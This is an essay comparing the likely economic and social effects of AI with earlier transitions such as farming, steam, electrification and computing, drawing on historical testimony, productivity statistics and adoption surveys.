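Other people did notice something odd. In "Signs of the Times" (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle called his era the Mechanical Age and complained that people had "grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand". He mentioned weavers losing their work to machines, but he was mostly worried about habits of mind, such as the belief that a well-designed institution could solve any problem. His examples of recent events that had shocked many people were religious and political, such as Parliament allowing Catholics and Protestant dissenters to hold public office.

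The railway was harder to ignore. The actress Fanny Kemble rode on a locomotive with the engineer George Stephenson in August 1830, a few weeks before the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. She found that with her eyes closed, the sensation of flying was "quite delightful". At the opening, a locomotive ran over the politician William Huskisson, who died that evening. When new lines opened from Paris in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine wrote that railways had killed space and left only time.

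Surviving testimony overrepresents people who wrote best or had the most to lose. The novelist William Thackeray, who was 19 when the Liverpool line opened, wrote in 1860, "We who have lived before railways were made, belong to another world." He was describing disorientation within a single lifetime, but he was a famous author writing some 30 years after the opening. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, were also unrepresentative. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, skilled workers led them, and the hardship of that decade was nothing special for the mass of unskilled workers.

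The term "industrial revolution" became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, more than a decade after the classic period had ended. A French diplomat had used the phrase in 1799, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. Earlier in the nineteenth century, people argued about "the machinery question", a much narrower idea.

### Dynamos and future shock

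Complaints of bewilderment become stronger after 1870, as we would expect from the growth figures. Henry Adams, an American historian born in 1838, wrote that a boy of 1854 stood nearer to the year 1 than to the year 1900. This is very close to DeLong's claim about 1905 and the Bronze Age, but Adams was writing from his own experience. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, he began to feel the forty-foot dynamos as a moral force, much as early Christians had felt the Cross. He wrote that the arrival of totally new forces had broken his "historical neck".

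Adams was an unusual witness. He was the grandson and great-grandson of presidents, and his education had prepared him for a public life that no longer had much room for him. Some of his bewilderment was about status. But he also tried to measure the change, and estimated that the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years from 1840 to 1900. He expected such forces to continue accelerating until people could barely keep up.

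Alvin Toffler made a similar forecast in *Future Shock* (1970). The title was his name for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each, and argued that most of the goods people used every day had come from the latest one. This was a fair enough description of what had happened since about 1900, but the forecast was badly timed, because productivity growth in the United States slowed sharply from 1973. Some of his psychological evidence came from research linking illness to events like bereavement, divorce and moving house, which mostly have causes other than technology.

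### Meeting industrial technology from outside

Britain developed its own machines over several generations, while other societies first encountered the machines when the technology was nearly fully developed. Those societies' experience is probably a closer match for rapid change caused by AI.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived off the capital of Japan with four American warships, two of them steamers. He came back the next year with presents, including a quarter-size steam locomotive and a circle of track, and Japanese officials took turns riding the train. Within 25 years of his first visit, the shogun's government had fallen, its successors had abolished the feudal domains and the samurai's hereditary stipends, and a railway ran from Tokyo to Yokohama.

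The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi was 18 when Perry arrived. He spent years learning Dutch, then the main language of Western science in Japan, and in 1859 walked to the new foreign settlement at Yokohama to try it out. The foreigners used English, so almost nobody understood him and he couldn't read the shop signs. He started over, this time with English. When he visited San Francisco in 1860, the machinery didn't surprise him much because he had read about it, but he was puzzled that nobody seemed to know or care what had become of George Washington's descendants. In 1875 he wrote that his generation had lived two lives in one body. Basil Hall Chamberlain, an Englishman who had taught in Japan since the 1870s, wrote in 1890 that living through the change made a man feel "preternaturally old", because he could remember the Middle Ages.

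Unlike Japan, the Crow people of Montana lost their independence. Plenty Coups, one of their chiefs, told his biographer about the years after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow had to settle on a reservation: "After this nothing happened." He had lived through a lot in those years and made several trips to Washington. But hunting and war had given Crow life its purpose, and nothing that came afterwards counted as an event in the same way.

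These accounts are much closer to what people fear from AI than anything Ricardo or even Carlyle wrote. But foreign guns and settlers caused much of the upheaval, so we can't attribute it all to the speed of technological change. Japan also had an advantage that no country will have with advanced AI, because it could learn from societies that had already been through the transition. From 1871 to 1873 many of its leaders toured America and Europe to see how industrial societies worked, and it hired foreign engineers who had built railways before.

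### The argument from past alarms

Many people who want to calm the public argue that new technologies have always scared people and that the fears have turned out to be overblown. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues that history shows technology makes lives better. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the author Adam Thierer calls technology "a friend of humanity". Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine scares, from writing and the bicycle to video games and the internet, and predicts that AI will be the tenth.

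This argument is in some tension with Shalizi's. If the industrial revolution was as overwhelming as he says, the people who found it alarming had some reason to.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that people have repeatedly and confidently predicted that technology would make us think less well, and that because all of those predictions were wrong, we should give the next one a lower probability. They don't think this settles the matter for AI, because earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of human reasoning, whereas AI can replace a step in the reasoning itself.

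How much the record lowers the probability depends on whether the past alarms were false, and some of the standard examples are poor. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BCE, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. By then writing was nearly 3,000 years old in Mesopotamia, and the Greeks had used their alphabet for about four centuries. Plato was making a point about teaching, and there is no sign of a panic. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* describes an Ohio school board that called the railway a device of Satan, and clergy in Baltimore who preached that the telegraph was the devil's work. It takes these stories from modern popular histories, so they are weak evidence of what most people thought at the time.

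Other fears came true. Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, attacked the printing press in the early 1470s for corrupting young girls with Ovid. He also complained that printers were driving scribes into poverty. Transformer points out that his monastery earned income from handmade manuscripts. His fear for the girls was presumably unfounded, but printing did destroy copying as a trade.

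Brookings also quotes a 16th-century vicar of Croydon who warned that "printing will root us out". That century England broke with Rome and closed its monasteries, and printed books helped the Protestant cause. The Dossier counts the Reformation among the benefits of printing, but to a Catholic priest it was the disaster the vicar had predicted. The wars of religion that followed killed millions of people.

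A commenter on Transformer's article describes an "Ad Normalis fallacy". Growing up with a technology makes us think it turned out fine, and the people who preferred the old way of life are no longer here to disagree. This is a good objection to treating every alarm as foolish, but it doesn't show that the critics were right overall. Someone can correctly predict the end of a way of life without showing that people will be worse off. Few of us, for example, would give up printed books to bring back the scriptorium.

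People can also predict a change correctly but blame the wrong technology for it. According to Brookings, early opponents of railways warned that horses would die out, ruining the farmers who grew hay and oats. For most of the 19th century, railways instead increased the demand for horses, because goods and passengers needed them to get to and from the station. Cars and tractors later replaced horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

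A fear can look overblown in hindsight because people acted on it and limited the harm. The Dossier includes the privacy scare that followed the Kodak camera of 1888 and remarks that photography did not end civilization. But two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, cited "instantaneous photographs" in 1890 when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and American courts and legislatures later adopted one. Brookings itself says that regulation was crucial in limiting the harm from earlier technologies. If so, the limited harm does not show that the warnings were baseless.

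Reassurances can also go out of date. Brookings argued that people need not fear thinking machines, partly because research on human-like AI was advancing more slowly than they feared. That was before the current generation of AI systems, and the claim about pace no longer holds.

The people giving the warnings are also less typical. Monks and clergymen were outsiders to the technologies they attacked, while Kitson and Transformer both observe that AI's own developers are now among those raising the alarm. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, is a partial precedent. According to The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026), the *New York Times* invited him to write about the future of machines in 1949 and turned down his drafts twice. In one surviving version, he warned that machines will do what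 we ask, and not what we ought to ask, and the histories of the printing press and the bicycle can't show whether he was right.

Insiders know more than monks did, but they also have more to gain. Townhall complains that the regulation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive would slow his competitors. A company may also like people to think its product is frighteningly powerful. Past false alarms are a fair reason to discount a frightened tone, but a specific prediction with a stated mechanism still needs to be answered in detail.

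### How people feel about AI

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's survey of 25 countries that year, the share more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea, although South Koreans are hardly less exposed to new technology.

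People seem to worry more about work in general than about their own jobs. Kitson cites an Irish poll in which 71% were worried about jobs. *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that nearly one in five American workers thought AI or automation was "very" or "somewhat" likely to replace them. These polls asked different questions in different countries, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But people can expect serious disruption and also expect to escape it, and if DeLong's one-fifth is a guide, most of those who do could be right.

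We can't compare these numbers with how people felt during transitions before the 1930s, when regular opinion polls with representative samples began. For Britain in 1829 we have Carlyle's essay, but it gives the view of one brilliant, gloomy man, while a Pew survey averages the answers of thousands of people. Many farm labourers at the time may have had no view of steam at all. It is better to compare answers to the same question in different years or countries, or to compare recent polls with those about automation from the 1950s and 1960s where the wording is close enough.

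Being "concerned" is also very different from what Fukuzawa or Plenty Coups described. They were looking back on changes that had already overturned their lives, while most respondents to AI surveys are guessing about changes that haven't reached them yet. The polls suggest that the public has noticed AI much earlier in its development than the British public noticed industrialisation. This is partly because companies now advertise the transition in advance and pollsters keep asking about it.

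## The delay between an invention and its effects

A technology can be famous for decades before it makes most workers more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in the early 1880s, and Henry Adams was marvelling at dynamos by 1900, but American manufacturers gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s. People who expect AI to raise productivity slowly often start from this case. It supports their view only if the causes of electricity's delay also apply to AI.

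### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made electrification a well-known example of the delay between an invention and its effects by comparing the dynamo with the computer. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery (David 1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, all the shafts turned all day even when only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

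Manufacturers moved away from this system in three steps:

1. They replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
2. They sorted the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and a motor of its own ("group drive").
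3. They gave every machine its own motor ("unit drive").

After the first step, the factory worked much as before but with a different engine. The third step removed the need for overhead shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work required. Materials moved through the plant faster, and a firm could alter one department without shutting down the others.

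The shares for the early years in the table below come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The last two come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
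| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

In American manufacturing, output per unit of all inputs combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Figures in Devine's article show the same shift. Output per hour rose 28% in the twenty years before 1919 and 72% in the ten years after. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by half in the 1920s.

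Factory owners had economic reasons to wait. Attaching an electric motor to the old shafts was a sensible way to improve an existing building, and David and Wright argue that replacing a factory that still worked usually didn't pay. Steam was also cheaper in big plants at first. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms only around the First World War, and the high investment of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants. Much of the delay therefore depended on how long the old buildings lasted.

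Electricity explains only part of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other. Without the labour market changes, electrification might have led to a weaker or later boom.

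### Steam was late for a different reason

Steam took even longer. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), Crafts estimated how many percentage points steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
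| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

These numbers are tiny at first because steam was a small part of the economy. Between 1800 and 1830 steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but the income from owning steam engines was only about 0.4% of national income. Crafts weights the growth of each kind of equipment by its share of income, so steam's contribution was about 0.02 percentage points a year (3.9 × 0.004). He adds more when steam power gets cheaper, but he assumes that it did not in those thirty years.

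Crafts estimates a delay of about 80 years after Watt's engine, patented in 1769. In the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), steam's effect peaks about a hundred years after the invention. The largest contribution came from railways, which hardly anyone had in mind in 1769.

Most mill owners delayed adopting steam because the engines weren't good enough yet, not because they were slow to reorganise around them. A year of steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, and in many places a water wheel was still the better buy. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers had learned to build boilers that could safely hold steam at high pressure. Even then, mining and cotton accounted for almost half of all the steam power in use.

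A general purpose technology can take effect late for at least two reasons. The early versions may be poor value, or they may be good but of little use until people reorganize their work around them. Faster technical progress directly shortens only the first kind of delay. AI models have improved very quickly, so most of the argument about AI is about the second kind.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

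The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1950 and 1972, but by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, while firms were filling their offices with computers.

David answered that someone in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about dynamos. Computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990, so computerisation had gone about as far by the late 1980s as factory electrification had at the start of the century. Growth in output per hour then rose more or less as David had hoped, from 1.54% a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. In the estimates Crafts uses, information technology accounts for the entire increase.

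Crafts reads the same history differently. He estimates that information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice steam's peak contribution. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because modern price indices adjust more fully for improvements in quality. He wonders whether the real paradox is that people expected so much of computers.

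The productivity boom that follows an invention may be short as well as late. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) accepts that studying electrification helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes: the computer boom, which faded disappointingly early, and the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove. If he is right, a big invention doesn't reliably lead to a long boom, even after a delay, and long booms can happen without a big recent invention.

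Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the delay more precisely in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain people, redesign their procedures and write new software. This work is an investment because it pays off over many years, but national accounts include the hours people spend on it and leave out most of what they produce.

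Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units a year. In the first year, it takes ten of them off production to redesign the firm's work around a new system. The other 90 make 9,000 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, from 100 to 90. But if we count the redesign as output too, and value it at the 1,000 units the ten would otherwise have made, output hasn't fallen. In the second year, all 100 work in production again, and the redesign helps them make 10,300 units. Measured productivity rises by 14%, from 90 to 103, though the real improvement on the old way of working is 3%. On a graph, the dip and then the rise look a bit like a letter J.

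Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put the level of American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

This theory can be used to excuse any fall in productivity, because productivity could fall whether a firm was investing wisely or wasting its money. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe research on American hospitals that installed electronic medical records. Hospitals in places with plenty of health-technology workers cut their costs after several years, but those without such workers nearby were still paying substantially more six years later and had gained little.

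### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call it "normal" because they expect people to have time to adjust and to stay in control while they do. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

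Their argument depends on separating four stages that news about AI often conflates. First, researchers invent a more capable model. Second, developers turn it into an application that does a particular job reliably. Third, people and firms adopt the application. Fourth, organisations, professions and laws adapt to it, which produces most of the economic benefit. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in the first can have almost no effect on the last.

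Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that many American hospitals had installed. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. The developers had an invention that seemed to work and had sold an application of it widely, but the application wasn't fit for the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when mistakes can kill, people will insist on slow testing in real conditions, as they have with self-driving cars.

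The rapid improvement of AI models since 2025 belongs mainly to the first stage, so it doesn't refute this view. AI that speeds up AI research doesn't refute it either, unless it also speeds up the later stages. Evidence that better models make adoption and adaptation much faster too would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Better models might do this, because a model that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking, and a firm can reorganise around it with less risk.

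### When did the clock start?

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technological change, argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) that AI is part of the computing revolution rather than a new one. She dates that revolution from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. In her scheme, a technological revolution takes about half a century or more. Investors first pour money into the new industries, often until a bubble bursts, and the benefits spread widely only later.

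If AI is a late stage of computing, much of the slow preparation is done, since firms already have networks, digital records and staff who are used to software. But in that case AI might only revive the computer boom that Krugman says faded early, which would be valuable but far less significant than the shift to farming or to industry.

Forecasts based on past delays also depend on the starting dates chosen. Steam took about 80 years to raise productivity, electricity about 40, and computers about 25 if we count from the microprocessor to the mid-1990s. With these dates, the delay roughly halved each time, so AI's might be about 12 years, which would put its effect on productivity in the mid-2030s if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But the first commercial computers went on sale in the early 1950s, and counting from then, computers took over 40 years, no less than electricity.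 If we count AI's delay from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the 12 years have already passed. Kishtainy's expectation that AI will affect productivity sooner than earlier general purpose technologies did is a reasonable guess, but we can't estimate how much sooner from three cases whose starting dates are debatable.

### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

Unlike electricity, AI arrives over networks that already exist. Power companies had to build stations and string wires across the country before most factories could buy cheap current, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new model the day it comes out. Developers need enormous data centres, but their customers don't have to build anything. This removes one of the two obstacles David and Wright identified but leaves the other, which was that firms already had a working arrangement built around something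 else.

AI is also unusually easy to use and to apply to new tasks, because people can ask for what they want in ordinary language. The history of the personal computer suggests that this flexibility will help less than expected. Buyers chose PCs over specialised word-processing machines because PCs seemed more flexible and easier to upgrade. But David argues that PCs did little to make groups of workers more productive. Staff spent time on fonts, formats, backups and upgrades, and made better-looking documents, but their work was organised as before.

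The internet followed a similar pattern. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a study of nearly 87,000 American workplaces in 2000. Email and web browsing, which needed little expertise, spread at least as readily in small towns as in large cities. Systems for managing a firm's whole operations spread faster in large cities, where firms could more easily find people to make them work. By analogy, chatbots should spread quickly almost everywhere, while firms that want to rebuild their work around AI will still need scarce skills.

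A third argument is that AI might do part of the reorganising itself, which has no real parallel in the earlier cases. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but AI can already write the software that connects old systems, convert records from one format to another and draft new procedures. In the example of the firm with 100 workers, suppose AI does most of the redesign and only two people have to leave production. Measured productivity then falls by 2% instead of 10%, and the extra 300 units a year make up for the lost output in eight months rather than more than three years.

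The best reason to doubt that AI's effects will be slow to arrive is that AI could help organisations reorganise around it, though this applies only to the cognitive parts of that work. Someone still has to decide which department loses its budget, persuade a regulator, or agree with an insurer on who will pay when the system gets something wrong. A model can write a proposal in a minute, but the committee that reviews it may still meet once a month. The length of the delay depends largely on how much of the reorganising is work a model can do and how much requires people to make decisions and reach agreements.

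### The evidence so far

Ordinary people have taken up AI quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Three years after IBM launched its PC, only about 20% were using a computer. But a PC cost thousands of dollars, and a chatbot is free to try. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores this difference in cost, as well as how much people use each technology.

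Hours of use are more informative. In the same research, workers used generative AI for just under 6% of all working hours. That is close to the electric motor's share of factory power in 1899, though hours and horsepower are very different measures. Generative AI reached this level in less than three years, while electricity took nearly twenty from Edison's first stations, but the productivity boom did not come until two decades after 1899.

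Users in the survey reported savings equal to about 1.6% of all the hours Americans work. If all that time had gone into extra output, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over three years, more than steam did at its peak. It almost certainly added less, because some people will have used the spare time to relax, and people are poor judges of how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025, when those in the trial were current, but the result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

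Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so a graph that joins the two series would exaggerate the growth in adoption. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). That is fast, but a firm can answer yes if one employee uses AI for one task.

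Most firms do not report higher profits from AI. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 37% reported some effect from AI, no more than a year earlier. The questions differed, so the two surveys' figures are not directly comparable. Over the same year, the proportion of large firms scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, rose from 27% to 40%. The J-curve predicts that investment will rise in the early years without more firms reporting an effect on profits. The same pattern would appear if many of these projects were failing.

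Software development is the most useful test. Programmers took up AI early, their product is already digital, and they have no old factories to rebuild. Early trials looked very promising. In one that Baily and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task almost 56% faster. But in results that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, and these steps remain bottlenecks even when code is easy to produce.

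A 30% rise in releases is still a big gain for a technology this new, but the speed of one task is not a measure of the economic effect. The evidence to late 2026 suggests that AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, and that firms don't profit as soon as their staff start using it.

Comparing new firms with old ones should help show whether the need to reorganise is delaying AI's effects. Manufacturers gained most from electricity when they built new plants around it, and a company founded since 2023 can organise itself around AI from the start. If the electric motor is a good guide, such companies should produce much more per worker than their established rivals, years before national productivity figures rise. If they don't, the need to reorganise probably isn't the cause of the delay.

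## What the transitions cost those who lived through them

The benefits of an invention can take decades to arrive, sometimes most of a working life. So even if a past transition turned out well for a country, it may not have turned out well for many of the people alive at the time. The best evidence on this comes from early farmers' skeletons and the wages of British textile workers.

### Early farmers' bones

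Early farmers left no written records, but we can learn something about their health from their bones and teeth. Children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become short adults. Childhood illness also interrupts the growth of tooth enamel and leaves permanent grooves. Starchy food rots teeth, and a long infection can scar bone.

On most of these measures, farmers look worse off than the foragers who came before them. At Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois, people came to depend on maize between about 950 and 1300 CE. Alan Goodman and colleagues (1984) found enamel defects in 45% of the earlier skeletons and 80% of the later ones. The share with porous skull bones, a possible sign of anaemia, rose from 14% to 52%. In 1979 Christy Turner compared dental studies from around the world and found decay in about 2% of foragers' teeth and 9% of farmers'.

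Height is harder to interpret, because the first farmers in much of Europe were migrants who may have been genetically shorter. To account for this, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) predicted the heights of 167 ancient Europeans from their DNA and compared them with the length of their bones. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. But a further adjustment for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, which could easily be due to chance.

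The link between farming and tooth decay also has exceptions. Rice farmers in Southeast Asia show no clear increase in decay, while foragers at Taforalt in Morocco, who ate a lot of acorns and pine nuts, had decay in about half of their adult teeth.

A more basic problem is that an illness marks the bones only if the person survives it for a while, so someone who dies within a week leaves a healthy-looking skeleton. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that more damaged skeletons could therefore mean that people had become better at surviving disease. Estimates of lifespan are even less reliable. A growing population has many children, so more of the people in its cemeteries are children, and the average age at death falls even if nobody's risk of dying has changed.

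There is good evidence that farming harmed people's teeth in most places. The evidence that it stunted growth is weaker, and the evidence that farmers died younger is weaker still. People may not have caught diseases from livestock until several thousand years after farming began. A 2025 study of DNA from about 1,300 ancient people in Europe and Asia found no pathogens that had come from animals until about 6,500 years ago.

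If farming did harm people's health, it did so over many generations. The change was so slow that a farmer could hardly have compared her life with a forager's, unless foragers still lived nearby. Farmers also had more children, so farming could spread without making anyone healthier. After a few centuries of population growth, going back was impossible because the land could not have fed so many foragers.

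### Spinners first, then weavers

In British textiles, we can follow the gains and losses within one lifetime. To make cotton cloth, spinners turn raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 18th century. With Samuel Crompton's spinning mule it took 2,000 hours in 1780, and with powered mules about 300 hours in 1795.

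The economic historian Robert Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that spinning machines caused the first large-scale technological unemployment. Most hand spinners were women working at home all over England, many of them in wool. Economists at the time thought the change had been fairly painless because cheap yarn created plenty of work for weavers. That was roughly true in Lancashire, but the weaving boom there did not help spinners elsewhere. Farm labourers' families had relied on the wife's spinning, and without it they ate potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett found Cotswold villages in decay because a blanket-making town no longer sent them wool to spin.

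Weaving did boom, though, because all that yarn had to be woven and weavers still worked by hand, mostly in their own homes. By the early 19th century, one British man in ten was weaving cotton, often for two or three times a labourer's pay. This table shows what happened next. There were 12 pence in a shilling and 240 in a pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly wage | Cotton factory workers | Power looms |
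|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | – | 75 pence | – | none |
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 | few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830–33 | 213,000–240,000 | 75 pence | 187,000–208,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – |

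Weavers' wages had peaked at 276 pence in 1805. These figures are estimates, and individual earnings varied a lot because weavers were paid by the piece. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and had about 47 left after costs such as rent and loom repairs. In 1833 such a family earned 12 shillings a week and had less than 8 left.

Hand weavers' high wages helped bring about the power loom, which ended those wages. The first commercial power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, made about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, averaged over the working day. A good hand weaver made 65. The loom was still profitable because it ran for longer hours, its operators were women on lower wages, and a second new machine prepared the yarn for it. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed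 about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing. Inventors would have had to spend money on developing it for many more years before earning any income. Irish linen manufacturers, who paid their weavers much less, went on using handlooms until wages rose after the famine of the 1840s.

But the power loom can't explain the whole collapse in hand weavers' wages. In 1820 a power loom was about as fast as a hand weaver, though it might run for 78 hours a week while a weaver worked 48. So the 14,150 power looms could do the work of about 23,000 hand weavers, or a tenth of the total. Yet wages had already fallen by 59% since 1806. Over the same period, 56,000 more people had taken up weaving, which was easy to learn. After 1815 the army and navy also discharged hundreds of thousands of men into a weak economy. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the collapse to the power loom, and they are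 clearly right about the years after 1820, when the machines became much faster and far more common.

There were as many handloom weavers in 1831 as in 1820, even though factory workers already earned 25% more in 1820. Some weavers hated the idea of the factory. They had chosen their own hours and worked at home with their families, whereas mill owners set the pace and punished lateness. But mill owners also preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and until the 1820s the mills had far too few jobs for everyone. A man of fifty who had woven all his life had few other jobs open to him.

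### The Luddites

The Luddites attacked machines mostly between 1811 and 1816. Their risings began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 among men who knitted stockings on frames, and these knitters broke about a thousand frames in the first year. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay. They often left other employers' frames alone, and had nothing against the frame itself, which had been invented over 200 years earlier.

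In 1812 the risings spread to Yorkshire, where skilled trimmers of woollen cloth attacked machines that did their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms and burned one down at Westhoughton. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The last big attack came in June 1816, when Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace-making machines in John Heathcoat's factory at Loughborough, and he moved his business to Devon.

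The Luddite stocking knitters were fighting over wages and standards, so the modern use of "Luddite" to mean someone afraid of new technology doesn't describe them. It fits the Yorkshire trimmers better, but they had good reason to be afraid, since their trade disappeared within a generation. Farm labourers also rioted from 1830 to 1832 in places where threshing machines had taken away the work that used to feed them in winter (Crafts 2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*).

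### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo was at first optimistic about machines. When the economist John Barton wrote to him in 1817 arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, Ricardo disagreed. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* and said there that he had been mistaken.

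His new argument uses an imaginary capitalist who starts each year with £13,000 worth of food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers. They normally produce £15,000 worth by the end of the year, so he consumes £2,000 as profit and starts again. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers next year. He is no poorer, since he owns the machine, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

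Ricardo did not want the government to discourage machinery, because he thought doing so would drive capital abroad. He also said he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear. In reality, he wrote, inventions came gradually, and capitalists could pay for machines out of new savings without taking money from wages. This qualification is less reassuring if a technology arrives quickly.

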